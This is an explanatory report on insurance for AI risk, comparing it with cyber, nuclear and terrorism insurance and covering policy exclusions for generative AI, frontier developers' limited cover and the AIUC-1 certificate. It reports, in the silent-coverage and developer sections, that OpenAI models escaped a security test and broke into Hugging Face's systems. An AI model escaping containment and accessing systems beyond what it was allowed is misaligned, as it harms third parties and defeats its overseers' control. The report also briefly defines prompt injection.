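Sharkey and Abraham predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, but such growth wouldn't show that insurers were making AI safer. The cyber market became large while insurers were still struggling to make their customers more secure. Sharkey and Abraham value that market at $16.5 billion in the United States alone, while Trout and colleagues put it at $16 billion worldwide. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but the market is large on either.

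Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests before serious harm occurs. Congress did not pass a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical industries until 2022, ten years after the workshop. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators will find it as hard as insurers do to decide which safeguards to require, and Trout makes the same point against them. Their history of cyber insurance therefore supports compulsory reporting more strongly than detailed safety rules.

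Trout first replies, again, that insurers can cheaply test live AI systems. An insurer could put a customer-service agent through 10,000 simulated conversations and count how often it revealed private data. The test would provide evidence about the current system and distinguish a well-protected agent from a poorly protected one built on the same model. For common failures like this one, the reply is a good answer to the lack of data.

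Testing is a weaker answer to the problem of competition. Cyber insurers could have hired experts to attack their customers' networks, but many used questionnaires because customers preferred them. AI insurers will be tempted to do the same unless testing becomes so cheap and unobtrusive that customers stop objecting. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to press for minimum standards, and they admit that insurers left to themselves will probably compete as cyber insurers did. Testing is also less informative about the rare disasters that a frontier developer might cause. Even if a test shows that a model can help with a serious attack, the insurer still won't know how likely anyone is to carry one out.

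Insurers could also set a rule for AI like the one on multi-factor authentication. Trout suggests that they might refuse to cover an AI product without certain defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. This approach should work wherever a safeguard is effective and easy to check. Insurers would first have to agree on which safeguard to require, and cyber insurers did so only after heavy losses.

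He also replies that even crude prices do some good. If premiums rise with a company's size and the scale of its AI use, expanding a risky business costs more, and some companies will expand less. Cyber insurance has been profitable on the whole, so such rough measures can predict total losses reasonably well.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to how much AI a company deploys, not how carefully. Suppose two developers of the same size each pay $10 million a year in premiums, and one can expect $4 million in annual claims while the other can expect $16 million. The careful developer pays $6 million more than its expected claims, and the careless one pays $6 million less. The premium gives both a reason to grow more slowly, but neither can lower it by becoming safer. In a voluntary market, either can also avoid the premium by not buying insurance. Crude pricing would therefore restrain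 the industry far more reliably if the law required cover.

Neither reply deals with the largest losses. Companies everywhere depend on the same operating systems and cloud services, so a single failure could lead a large share of an insurer's customers to file claims at once. Cyber insurers have asked the US government several times to promise to pay for such a catastrophe. Without that promise, many have excluded attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure, and they limit how much cover they sell. They also pass about half of their premiums on to reinsurers. AI is at least as concentrated, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business use.

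## Nuclear and terrorism insurance with government backing

The federal government has backed nuclear insurance since 1957 but still offers no similar backing for cyber insurance. That year, Congress required power companies to carry insurance and limited their liability for a nuclear accident. Commercial property insurers got federal help in 2002, after the September 11, 2001 attacks had led many of them to stop covering terrorism.

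### A duty to insure and a limit on liability

In the 1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but the companies feared that one bad accident would ruin them. Insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of liability cover. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the federal agency that licenses reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But a severe accident could cost far more than $60 million.

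The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to carry this private cover and provided up to $500 million in federal money on top of it. In return, the Act limited what operators could lose to lawsuits by capping the total that victims could collect at $560 million, the sum of the private and federal money.

Congress later moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Under a 1975 amendment, the operators of all large reactors must contribute if any one of those reactors has an accident. These contributions gradually replaced federal money as companies built more reactors. The federal money for large reactors ended in November 1982, when the 80th received its licence.

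The system also channels the cost of claims to the plant's operator, whose policy covers anyone who helped cause the accident, such as the maker of a faulty valve. Otherwise every supplier would want its own policy, and one accident could lead to claims on all those policies. Insurers would sell less cover to each supplier because of this accumulation risk. After a severe release of radiation, operators must waive most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anybody was careless. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a reactor depends on this system to pay for damage to its house.

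### Who would pay for a $20 billion accident

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current limits. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the operators pay a "retrospective premium" of up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. The industry can therefore owe at most about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor.

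Suppose an accident at one reactor does $20 billion of damage to the public. The money would come from these sources:

| Source | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge, about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| No assigned source | $3.7 billion | $20 billion |

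Congress would have to decide what to do about the last $3.7 billion. It has committed to considering further relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

Victims might also wait a long time for the rest. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so even the standard payments would take seven years to collect in full. Once payouts passed 15 percent of the available funds, a federal court would have to approve a plan for deciding whose claims to pay first.

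Nobody has ever had to use the second layer. The largest American test of the insurance was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when $140 million of private cover was available. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned a total of several thousand dollars they didn't need. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

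### Pricing reactors with no accident history

The first nuclear insurers had no record of reactor accidents to work from, and today's insurers still have very little. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, now writes all the liability policies. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, who took much of their material on insurance from ANI, it sets premiums largely by judgment. Its underwriters compare reactors by type, size, containment and location. A large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside, because an accident there could hurt more people and damage more valuable property.

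The underwriters then compare the reactor's operating record with those of the other reactors and apply a credit or a charge. They look at releases of radioactive material, unusual events and the operator's compliance with the regulator's rules. ANI's engineers also inspect the sites, and their findings can lead to a surcharge on the basic premium. An operator can therefore lower its premium by running the plant better. Cyber insurers made this hard for their customers by relying on revenue and industry to set premiums. But a reactor's size and location affect its premium most, and an operator can do little about either after building the plant.

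Trout reports that the inspectors' ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with a normally confidential safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. This suggests that the surcharges reflect real differences in safety. It is weaker evidence that insurers discover dangers others miss, because they base premiums partly on an operator's record with the regulator.

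In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover. Ignoring expenses and smaller claims, an insurer charging that price would break even if about one site in 455 suffered a full loss each year. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The leading government-commissioned study had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' figure was closer.

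Trout takes this as a sign that insurers can price a rare catastrophe well. The insurers were right to be more cautious than the government's experts. But a premium also has to cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have thought a catastrophe was less likely than their prices implied.

Refunds complicate the calculation further. ANI puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years and returns what claims have not used up. In 2018 it returned 70 percent of operators' 2008 premiums. If it did the same with the 2025 premiums, a $1.1 million policy would end up costing $330,000, and the break-even odds would be about one in 1,500. Refunds are a sensible answer to the lack of data, because insurers can charge a cautious price at the start and operators get much of the money back if that price proves too high.

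The insurers have remained cautious about how much they will cover. They offered $60 million in 1957, equivalent to $546 million in 2019 dollars, and their limit in 2019 was $450 million. More than sixty years of premiums and inspections had made them willing to keep a larger share of each policy instead of passing it to reinsurers, but had not raised the real value of the cover.

### The mutual that insures the plants themselves

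The Price-Anderson Act deals with harm to the public and does not require an operator to insure its own plant. The NRC added that requirement in a separate regulation after Three Mile Island, because it worried that an operator might be unable to afford the clean-up. Each site must now have at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the reactor after an accident.

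Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) currently sells this cover to American operators. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so a large claim by one power company costs the others money. It also reinsures part of ANI's liability policies (27 percent in 2019), so its members bear some of the cost of accidents that hurt the public.

NEIL employs nuclear engineers and hires others to help its members prevent losses. Trout (2024) writes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL also requires its members to belong to INPO, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. INPO normally keeps its criticism private. In one case, after a utility's managers had ignored its warnings for a long time, INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

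If NEIL runs short of money, it can demand up to ten times each member's annual premium, though it has never done so. To make sure that members could pay, it requires them to keep an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral (InsuranceNewsNet, *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*). The mutual therefore learns of a member's financial trouble before any accident.

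### Does the liability limit make operators less careful?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability limit a subsidy. Without it, operators would have to buy more insurance or risk more of their own money, and nuclear electricity would cost more. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan shows how far the damage from an accident could exceed the limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while Arceneaux and colleagues estimate the total damage at more than $200 billion. Because Fukushima involved three reactors, a similar American accident would have a higher limit of $47.8 billion, about half the lower estimate.

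The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. Suppose an accident at one reactor could do $200 billion of damage, about $184 billion more than the industry would have to pay. If the chance of such an accident were one in 100,000 a year, the operator would be getting free protection worth about $1.8 million a year, more than the average premium for its $500 million of private cover. If the chance were one in a million, the protection would be worth about $184,000 a year.

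Supporters reply that the limit has little effect on how careful companies are, because a bankrupt company can't pay anyway. Trout argues that a limit well above what the company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, is better than unlimited liability that can't be collected in full. This is convincing as far as compensating victims is concerned, because few power companies could find $16.3 billion on their own and the Act makes the whole industry contribute.

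It is less convincing as an account of the operator's incentives. The company that caused the $20 billion accident would pay at most $165.9 million for each reactor it owned, the same as every other company in the scheme. A company with one reactor and $5 billion in assets could lose all of them under ordinary liability law, but under the Act it would pay about 3 percent of that sum for the harm it did to the public. The other operators would pay nearly all the rest, whether the accident resulted from carelessness or bad luck.

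The same arrangement gives operators a reason to watch each other. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.6 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. No company would want to inspect all the others itself, since it would pay for all the inspections and its competitors would get most of the benefit. INPO solves this problem by inspecting plants on behalf of all the companies.

The shared payments seem to have been only part of the reason. Congress created them in 1975, but the industry did not set up INPO until 1979, after Three Mile Island. Trout, who has proposed a similar mutual for frontier AI developers, attributes the industry's self-regulation partly to peer pressure, the constant threat of government action and the fear that one company's accident would destroy public trust in all of them. Companies can face these pressures even without shared payments.

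An operator also has a great deal to lose on its own site, regardless of the Act's limit on liability. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million and took about 12 years, and the owner also lost the reactor. Insurers paid only $71 million for claims by the public and the related legal costs. The liability limit therefore probably makes very little difference to how carefully a company guards against that kind of accident. It matters more for precautions that would protect neighbours from radiation but do little to save the reactor.

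Insurers and mutuals have never been the only source of safety precautions at American nuclear plants. A federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has licensed commercial reactors before they could operate and inspected them throughout. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the insurance pool's visits as a supplement to those by the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2019 the NRC recorded 422 findings from its inspections, more than 99 percent of them of very low significance. A plant's good record may be due to the regulator, the insurer, INPO or the owner's fear of losing an expensive machine, and no American reactor has run under insurance alone to provide a comparison.

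In 2026 the NRC proposed its most comprehensive update to power plant licensing in decades. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the update would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". If operators end up with fewer public requirements, safety may depend somewhat more on the insurers' surcharges and INPO's visits.

Public backing made it possible to start a private nuclear industry and gave victims access to far more money than one company's insurance would provide. The direct cost to taxpayers has been negligible, but for almost seventy years they have carried the risk of damages above the liability limit, and the large operators have not paid for this protection. No accident has exceeded the limit, so the low cost to date doesn't show what a fair price for carrying that risk would have been.

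### Why terrorism insurance disappeared

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers had to pay $32.5 billion, more than for any previous event. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose to more than 275 times what it had been.

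Before the attacks, terrorists had already caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars in the United States and elsewhere, and insurers had kept covering terrorism without charging for it. Trout describes the attacks as a risk entirely outside what insurers had considered, but that is true only of their scale. Because insurers had not been pricing the risk, they then had no basis for deciding how much to charge, and many preferred not to sell the cover.

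The withdrawal hurt businesses that had suffered no damage. A bank that lends for an office tower usually requires the owner to insure it, because the building is the bank's security if the owner stops paying. Without terrorism cover, a developer might be unable to borrow the money to build. Trout and colleagues write that the collapse of this insurance grounded aviation and froze construction, though "froze" is probably too strong for construction as a whole, because the problem mainly affected large buildings in prominent places.

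The US government stopped flights on September 11 for security reasons. Days later, aviation insurers gave notice that they would reduce their cover for harm to people and property on the ground from terrorists using an aircraft. Airlines needed much more cover than that to satisfy the companies that leased them planes or lent them money. The United States and other governments provided it, because a lack of insurance could have grounded the airlines again.

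### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to buy cover, whereas the terrorism law mainly places duties on insurers. Insurers that sell commercial property and liability policies within the scheme must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. The federal law doesn't set the price, and most customers may decline the cover. Workers' compensation insurance is an exception, because state laws generally require it to cover terrorism.

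In return, the government shares the cost of a large attack once the Treasury has certified it as an act of terrorism and the industry's insured losses have passed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the law covers. The government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's remaining insured losses.

For example, an insurer with $1 billion in such premiums has a deductible of $200 million. If an attack leaves it with $700 million of claims, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government pays the other $400 million.

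The scheme covers up to $100 billion of insured losses a year, including the share insurers pay. An insurer that has paid its deductible owes nothing for losses above that level, and Congress would again have to decide whether to help. The limit is about three times the insured losses from the September 11 attacks, before adjusting for inflation.

Congress has renewed the law several times and gradually made insurers bear more of the losses. In 2003 their deductible was 7 percent of premiums, and the government paid 90 percent of losses above it. As with nuclear power, government backing was largest when private insurers were least willing to take the risk, and it shrank as they became more willing.

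Nuclear insurers rely on this second federal promise too. Several companies left the ANI pool after September 11 because its policies covered terrorism at reactors. The pool then put a single limit on its terrorism cover for the whole industry, so claims from an attack on one plant would have left less money for the others. After Congress passed the Act, ANI went back to a separate limit for each policy. It told Arceneaux and colleagues that it would probably return to the shared limit if the law lapsed. The nuclear insurance market had compulsory customers, regular inspections and decades of profits, but it could not fully absorb the new terrorism risk by itself.

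The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act brought terrorism coverage back to the market and helped lenders and builders plan. The Treasury paid no claims under the act in its first two decades. It charges no premium in advance, but after an attack it can recover some or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial policyholders, including those who suffered no loss.

The free reinsurance also gives insurers less reason to find out how well their customers protect their buildings, because the federal share is the same either way. They still have some reason, because they pay a deductible and a fifth of the remaining losses, which can be large. Since 2001 specialist firms have begun to model terrorism risk, and there is evidence that prices now differ at least by industry. A discount for better barriers or guards is harder to calculate, because an attacker who finds one building well defended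 may choose another, which the same insurer may also cover.

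## General insurers and AI exclusions

Federal law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to most businesses, but no similar law requires them to offer cover for AI. Most of today's business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, because insurers wrote them without AI in mind. Since January 2026, insurers have had the option of adding standard clauses that exclude AI, though most must file the wording with state insurance regulators first.

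### One chatbot error, four possible policies

A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's rules didn't allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. The mistake cost it C$812, according to CSIS.

Suppose an American airline faced the same claim and none of its policies mentioned AI. It might turn to any of four policies:

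- An errors and omissions policy pays when a company's mistake costs a client money. This is the closest match, but the insurer could argue that selling tickets isn't one of the professional services it agreed to cover.
- A cyber policy may cover failures of the airline's computer systems. The insurer could reply that nobody attacked the system and that it never stopped working.
- A general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A customer who only lost money has suffered none of these, but one whom the chatbot falsely accused of fraud might have a claim.
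- A directors and officers policy might pay if shareholders later sued the airline's managers for exaggerating what the chatbot could do.

The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives other examples of AI losses that more than one type of policy might cover, including privacy claims and the failure of a logistics system. With silent coverage like this, the airline may have cover that its insurer never charged for, or it may discover after a loss that it has none.

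A loss of C$812 is rarely worth going to court over, but if the chatbot made the same promise to 10,000 customers, the airline would owe C$8.12 million. If the airline's policy had a deductible of C$25,000 per claim, the insurer would pay nothing if each customer's loss counted as a separate claim, but nearly C$8.1 million if they all counted as one. An insurer that had considered chatbots would have specified in the policy how to count these losses.

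Trout and colleagues estimate that silent coverage accounts for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. It can be unclear whether older policy wording covers what agents do. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some cyber policies cover the actions of a "user", and CSIS notes that a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover those of a rogue agent.

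### What the standard exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers start from. It published its AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three versions:

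| Form | What it removes from general liability cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part that covers products and completed work |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, the forms define this as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. ChatGPT clearly fits this definition. A camera system that checks parts on a production line is harder to classify because it creates no content, but an insurer could call its pass or fail result a response.

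The words "arising out of" may matter even more than the definition. Many American courts read them as requiring only a loose causal link, although courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly. In an example from Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a builder uses AI to help prepare a drawing that contains an error, and part of the structure fails. Even if an engineer had reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies. The builder might lose its cover for the whole accident because it used AI in one step of the work.

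The ISO forms would not affect the airline's claim, since general liability insurance already didn't cover purely financial losses. Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's removes cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, including to create or send communications, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If the airline's errors and omissions policy included that clause, the insurer could refuse to pay for the chatbot's promise.

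CSIS objects most to the word "alleged", because a customer's lawyer could remove the company's cover just by mentioning AI in the lawsuit. The danger is real, but the word is common in American liability insurance. The standard pollution exclusion also applies to "alleged" releases, because insurers usually have to pay for a policyholder's defence based on what the lawsuit claims, before anyone knows whether it is true. Berkley's clause is unusual because it applies to any use of AI by anyone. Businesses now use AI for so many things that few lawsuits would clearly fall outside the exclusion.

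Some insurers still cover AI-related losses but cap payouts for them at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that ISO was drafting new exclusions for AI agents.

### How many policies carry an exclusion?

More than 60 insurance groups, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway, have filed to use AI exclusions. According to CSIS, the technology publication The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, filed for one and then said it had no plans to use it.

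The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. It found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Of these, 2,369 were in force, meaning the insurer could use the form in that state. An insurer that files one form in 40 states can therefore add 40 records without changing any customer's policy.

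The trade press has sometimes confused filing records with policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same 2,369 filing records, not a count of policies. The true number of policies could be much lower, or much higher, since a single record can apply to every customer an insurer has in a state. The records probably also miss some exclusions, because "surplus lines" insurers, which take on unusual risks, generally don't have to file their wording, and some already exclude AI. CSIS says that no institution has a national picture of what the exclusions leave uncovered.

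Most insurers still seem to be silent on AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, September 2026). But Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers would probably go on to use the exclusions they had filed. Business policies usually run for a year, so an insurer that filed in early 2026 will have had a chance to add the exclusion to nearly all its policies by early 2027.

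### The case for and against exclusions

An insurer that covers AI without charging for it could face a large loss. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes an entire production run of faulty goods before anyone notices. A human inspector might have missed one bad unit, but the camera's error could lead to thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little loss history to price this risk.

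Exclusions also make gaps in cover clear, so companies whose policies exclude AI can look for cover elsewhere. This demand gives insurers a reason to develop and price new policies. Lloyd's of London took a similar approach to cyber risk from 2020, requiring its insurers to state in each policy whether they covered or excluded cyber losses.

A few specialist insurers sell AI policies, but Rosanes reported in August 2026 that no "admitted" product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer on terms filed with the regulator) replaced the cover lost to AI exclusions. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies.

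Exclusions can also make it harder for insurers to learn how to prevent AI losses. To settle a claim, an insurer has to find out what went wrong and how much it cost. An insurer that excludes AI can stop investigating once it has shown that AI was involved, so it won't learn whether a human check or a better test would have prevented the loss. It also has no reason to ask its customers to adopt either. It is less clear how much knowledge the industry loses this way, because insurers with silent policies, which don't mention AI, weren't learning much either. In a 2025 survey, the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI when they sold a policy.

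How an exclusion affects AI safety depends on the customer's finances. A large retailer that loses its cover has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, which gives it more reason to test the chatbot. A small contractor may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay damages. Losing cover then gives it much less reason to be careful, and an injured person may get nothing.

In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He wanted insurers to discuss how AI changes their risks and how losses might accumulate, and noted that there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often a new version of an old risk, and that nobody will be able to separate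 it from the other causes of a loss.

Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad, but Studer's point is still a good one. If a delivery driver follows a route planned by one AI system, reads a message written by another and then hits a cyclist, the insurer and the driver's employer could argue for years about whether the accident arose out of AI. Doyle's remark about claims is less helpful to his side, because few claims so far would be consistent with AI being either a minor risk or a rare but very expensive one.

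### Why CSIS thinks insurers are retreating

CSIS explains insurers' retreat from AI coverage using nine criteria for an insurable risk, published in 1982 by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re. The Geneva Association applied the criteria to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three and raised serious problems under five others. In its main discussion, CSIS lists the three failed criteria as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry, but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

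The maximum loss is a problem for insurers because many businesses depend on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

CSIS lists cases ranging from Air Canada's C$812 to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic to show that there is no typical AI loss. It wrongly attributes them all to systems that confidently produce false content. The Anthropic case was about the company's use of pirated books, and in another listed case, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used AI to impersonate executives. An insurer that priced chatbot errors, copyright disputes and fraud separately would face a much narrower range of losses for each.

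CSIS considers information asymmetry the most basic failure. An insurer can't see which models a customer uses, what for, or whether the customer's stated safeguards exist, so it may exclude AI even for a careful customer. This is the best-supported part of CSIS's diagnosis, since cyber insurers had the same trouble with their questionnaires.

CSIS makes four recommendations:

| Recommendation | Who would have to act |
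|---|---|
| Build a shared database of AI incidents | The federal standards agency NIST could run a voluntary one now. Compulsory reports of severe incidents would probably need a new law. |
| Decide how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI | State insurance regulators, with federal advice. CSIS says no new law is needed. |
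| Prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses | Congress |
| License independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems, and develop standards for them | Governments would issue the licences. Private groups could draft the standards. |

All four recommendations need some government involvement, though insurers could start on parts of them alone by stating their position on AI in each policy and pooling claims data as cyber insurers eventually did. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of IVOs, sponsored the report, so the fourth recommendation deserves extra scrutiny. The case for better incident data is stronger, because Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can make AI safer, also want it.

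CSIS prefers a backstop based on the nuclear model, in which private insurance pays first, the industry second and the government last. Trout and colleagues outline a version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS acknowledges that AI is a harder case. Reactors are at known sites, but a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator, so Congress would have to define in advance which losses count as one AI catastrophe.

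Sharkey and Abraham expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. They think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated and point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But a backstop that never pays out can still give insurers less reason to study the largest risks, as free federal reinsurance does for terrorism.

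CSIS also warns that, for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. So far, there is little sign of this with AI. In a survey that Rosanes cites, 38 percent of contractors reported a measurable business effect from AI in 2026, up from 17 percent in 2025, while insurers were filing exclusions for the policies contractors usually buy. Many contractors may not have noticed the exclusions yet. They might become more cautious once an insurer refuses a large claim or clients start asking for proof of AI cover.

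### What frontier developers carry

Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but not much compared with the lawsuits they face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Kalinich of Aon, which arranged the cover, said insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement, which was five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit. Anthropic submitted the filing, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 so that it could sell shares to the public. The filing also discloses that Anthropic has promised to cover some of other parties' losses without a cap, and that its directors' and officers' insurance is getting more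 expensive.

Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies that sell shares list many risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects such an event. The warning is consistent with Trout's estimate that one company can buy at most $20 billion of liability cover.

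*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, more than six times the insurance coverage that Trout thinks it could buy. Anthropic could pay for most accidents itself, but it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so the money may be gone by the time a court orders damages. Even the full $131 billion would cover less than 1 percent of the $16 trillion catastrophe that Weil considers possible.

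OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered a captive, an insurance company that a business sets up and owns to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance, which may be easier than finding an ordinary insurer. But unless the captive passes some of the risk to reinsurers, no outsider loses money when the developer is careless, so no outsider has a financial reason to inspect the developer. CSIS also points out that captives do nothing for the developers' customers.

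Those customers carry much of the risk under their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for a model that then causes it a $2 million loss. The developer would owe at most $60,000, and if the company's own insurance policies excluded AI, the company would bear the other $1.94 million.

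A contractual limit on claims binds only those who agreed to it, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the AI community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

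## The AIUC-1 certificate and insurance for AI agents

A business that loses AI cover under its ordinary policies can turn to a small but growing number of specialists. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, has built the most developed scheme, which combines a standard for AI agents with tests, a certificate and insurance. No law requires companies to use any of these.

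AIUC launched publicly on July 23, 2025, with $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been the first product hire at Anthropic, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Kvist thinks government rules are hard to get right and AI developers are already retreating from their voluntary promises, and that he sees insurance as a third way to influence developers.

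AIUC's founders expect customers to create the demand. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) gives copyright as a precedent. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over what its AI tools produced. OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months, and smaller sellers bought insurance to make their own promises believable. This is a good example of a market spreading protection without a law, though the customers here were protecting themselves.

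### Who does each job

AIUC described how the scheme works in July 2026, in a filing to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* and the company's earlier announcements give this division of labour:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard, AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Test the agent | AIUC |
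| Audit the company's policies and safeguards | An outside firm that AIUC has accredited |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Arrange the insurance | AIUC |
| Pay the claims | Established insurers that the announcements don't name |

Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, which conflicts with AIUC's filing. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a certified company, and the filing is the better authority on AIUC's procedure.

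The applicant chooses its auditor, but in February 2026 AIUC had accredited only one firm, according to a listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace. Under the rules described in the listing, an auditor may not also help the applicant prepare, which stops it from checking its own work. The British standards company BSI now offers the audit too, as it explains in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

### How a company gets certified

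The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 contains 51 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection and similar attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Stop the agent from straying outside its job |
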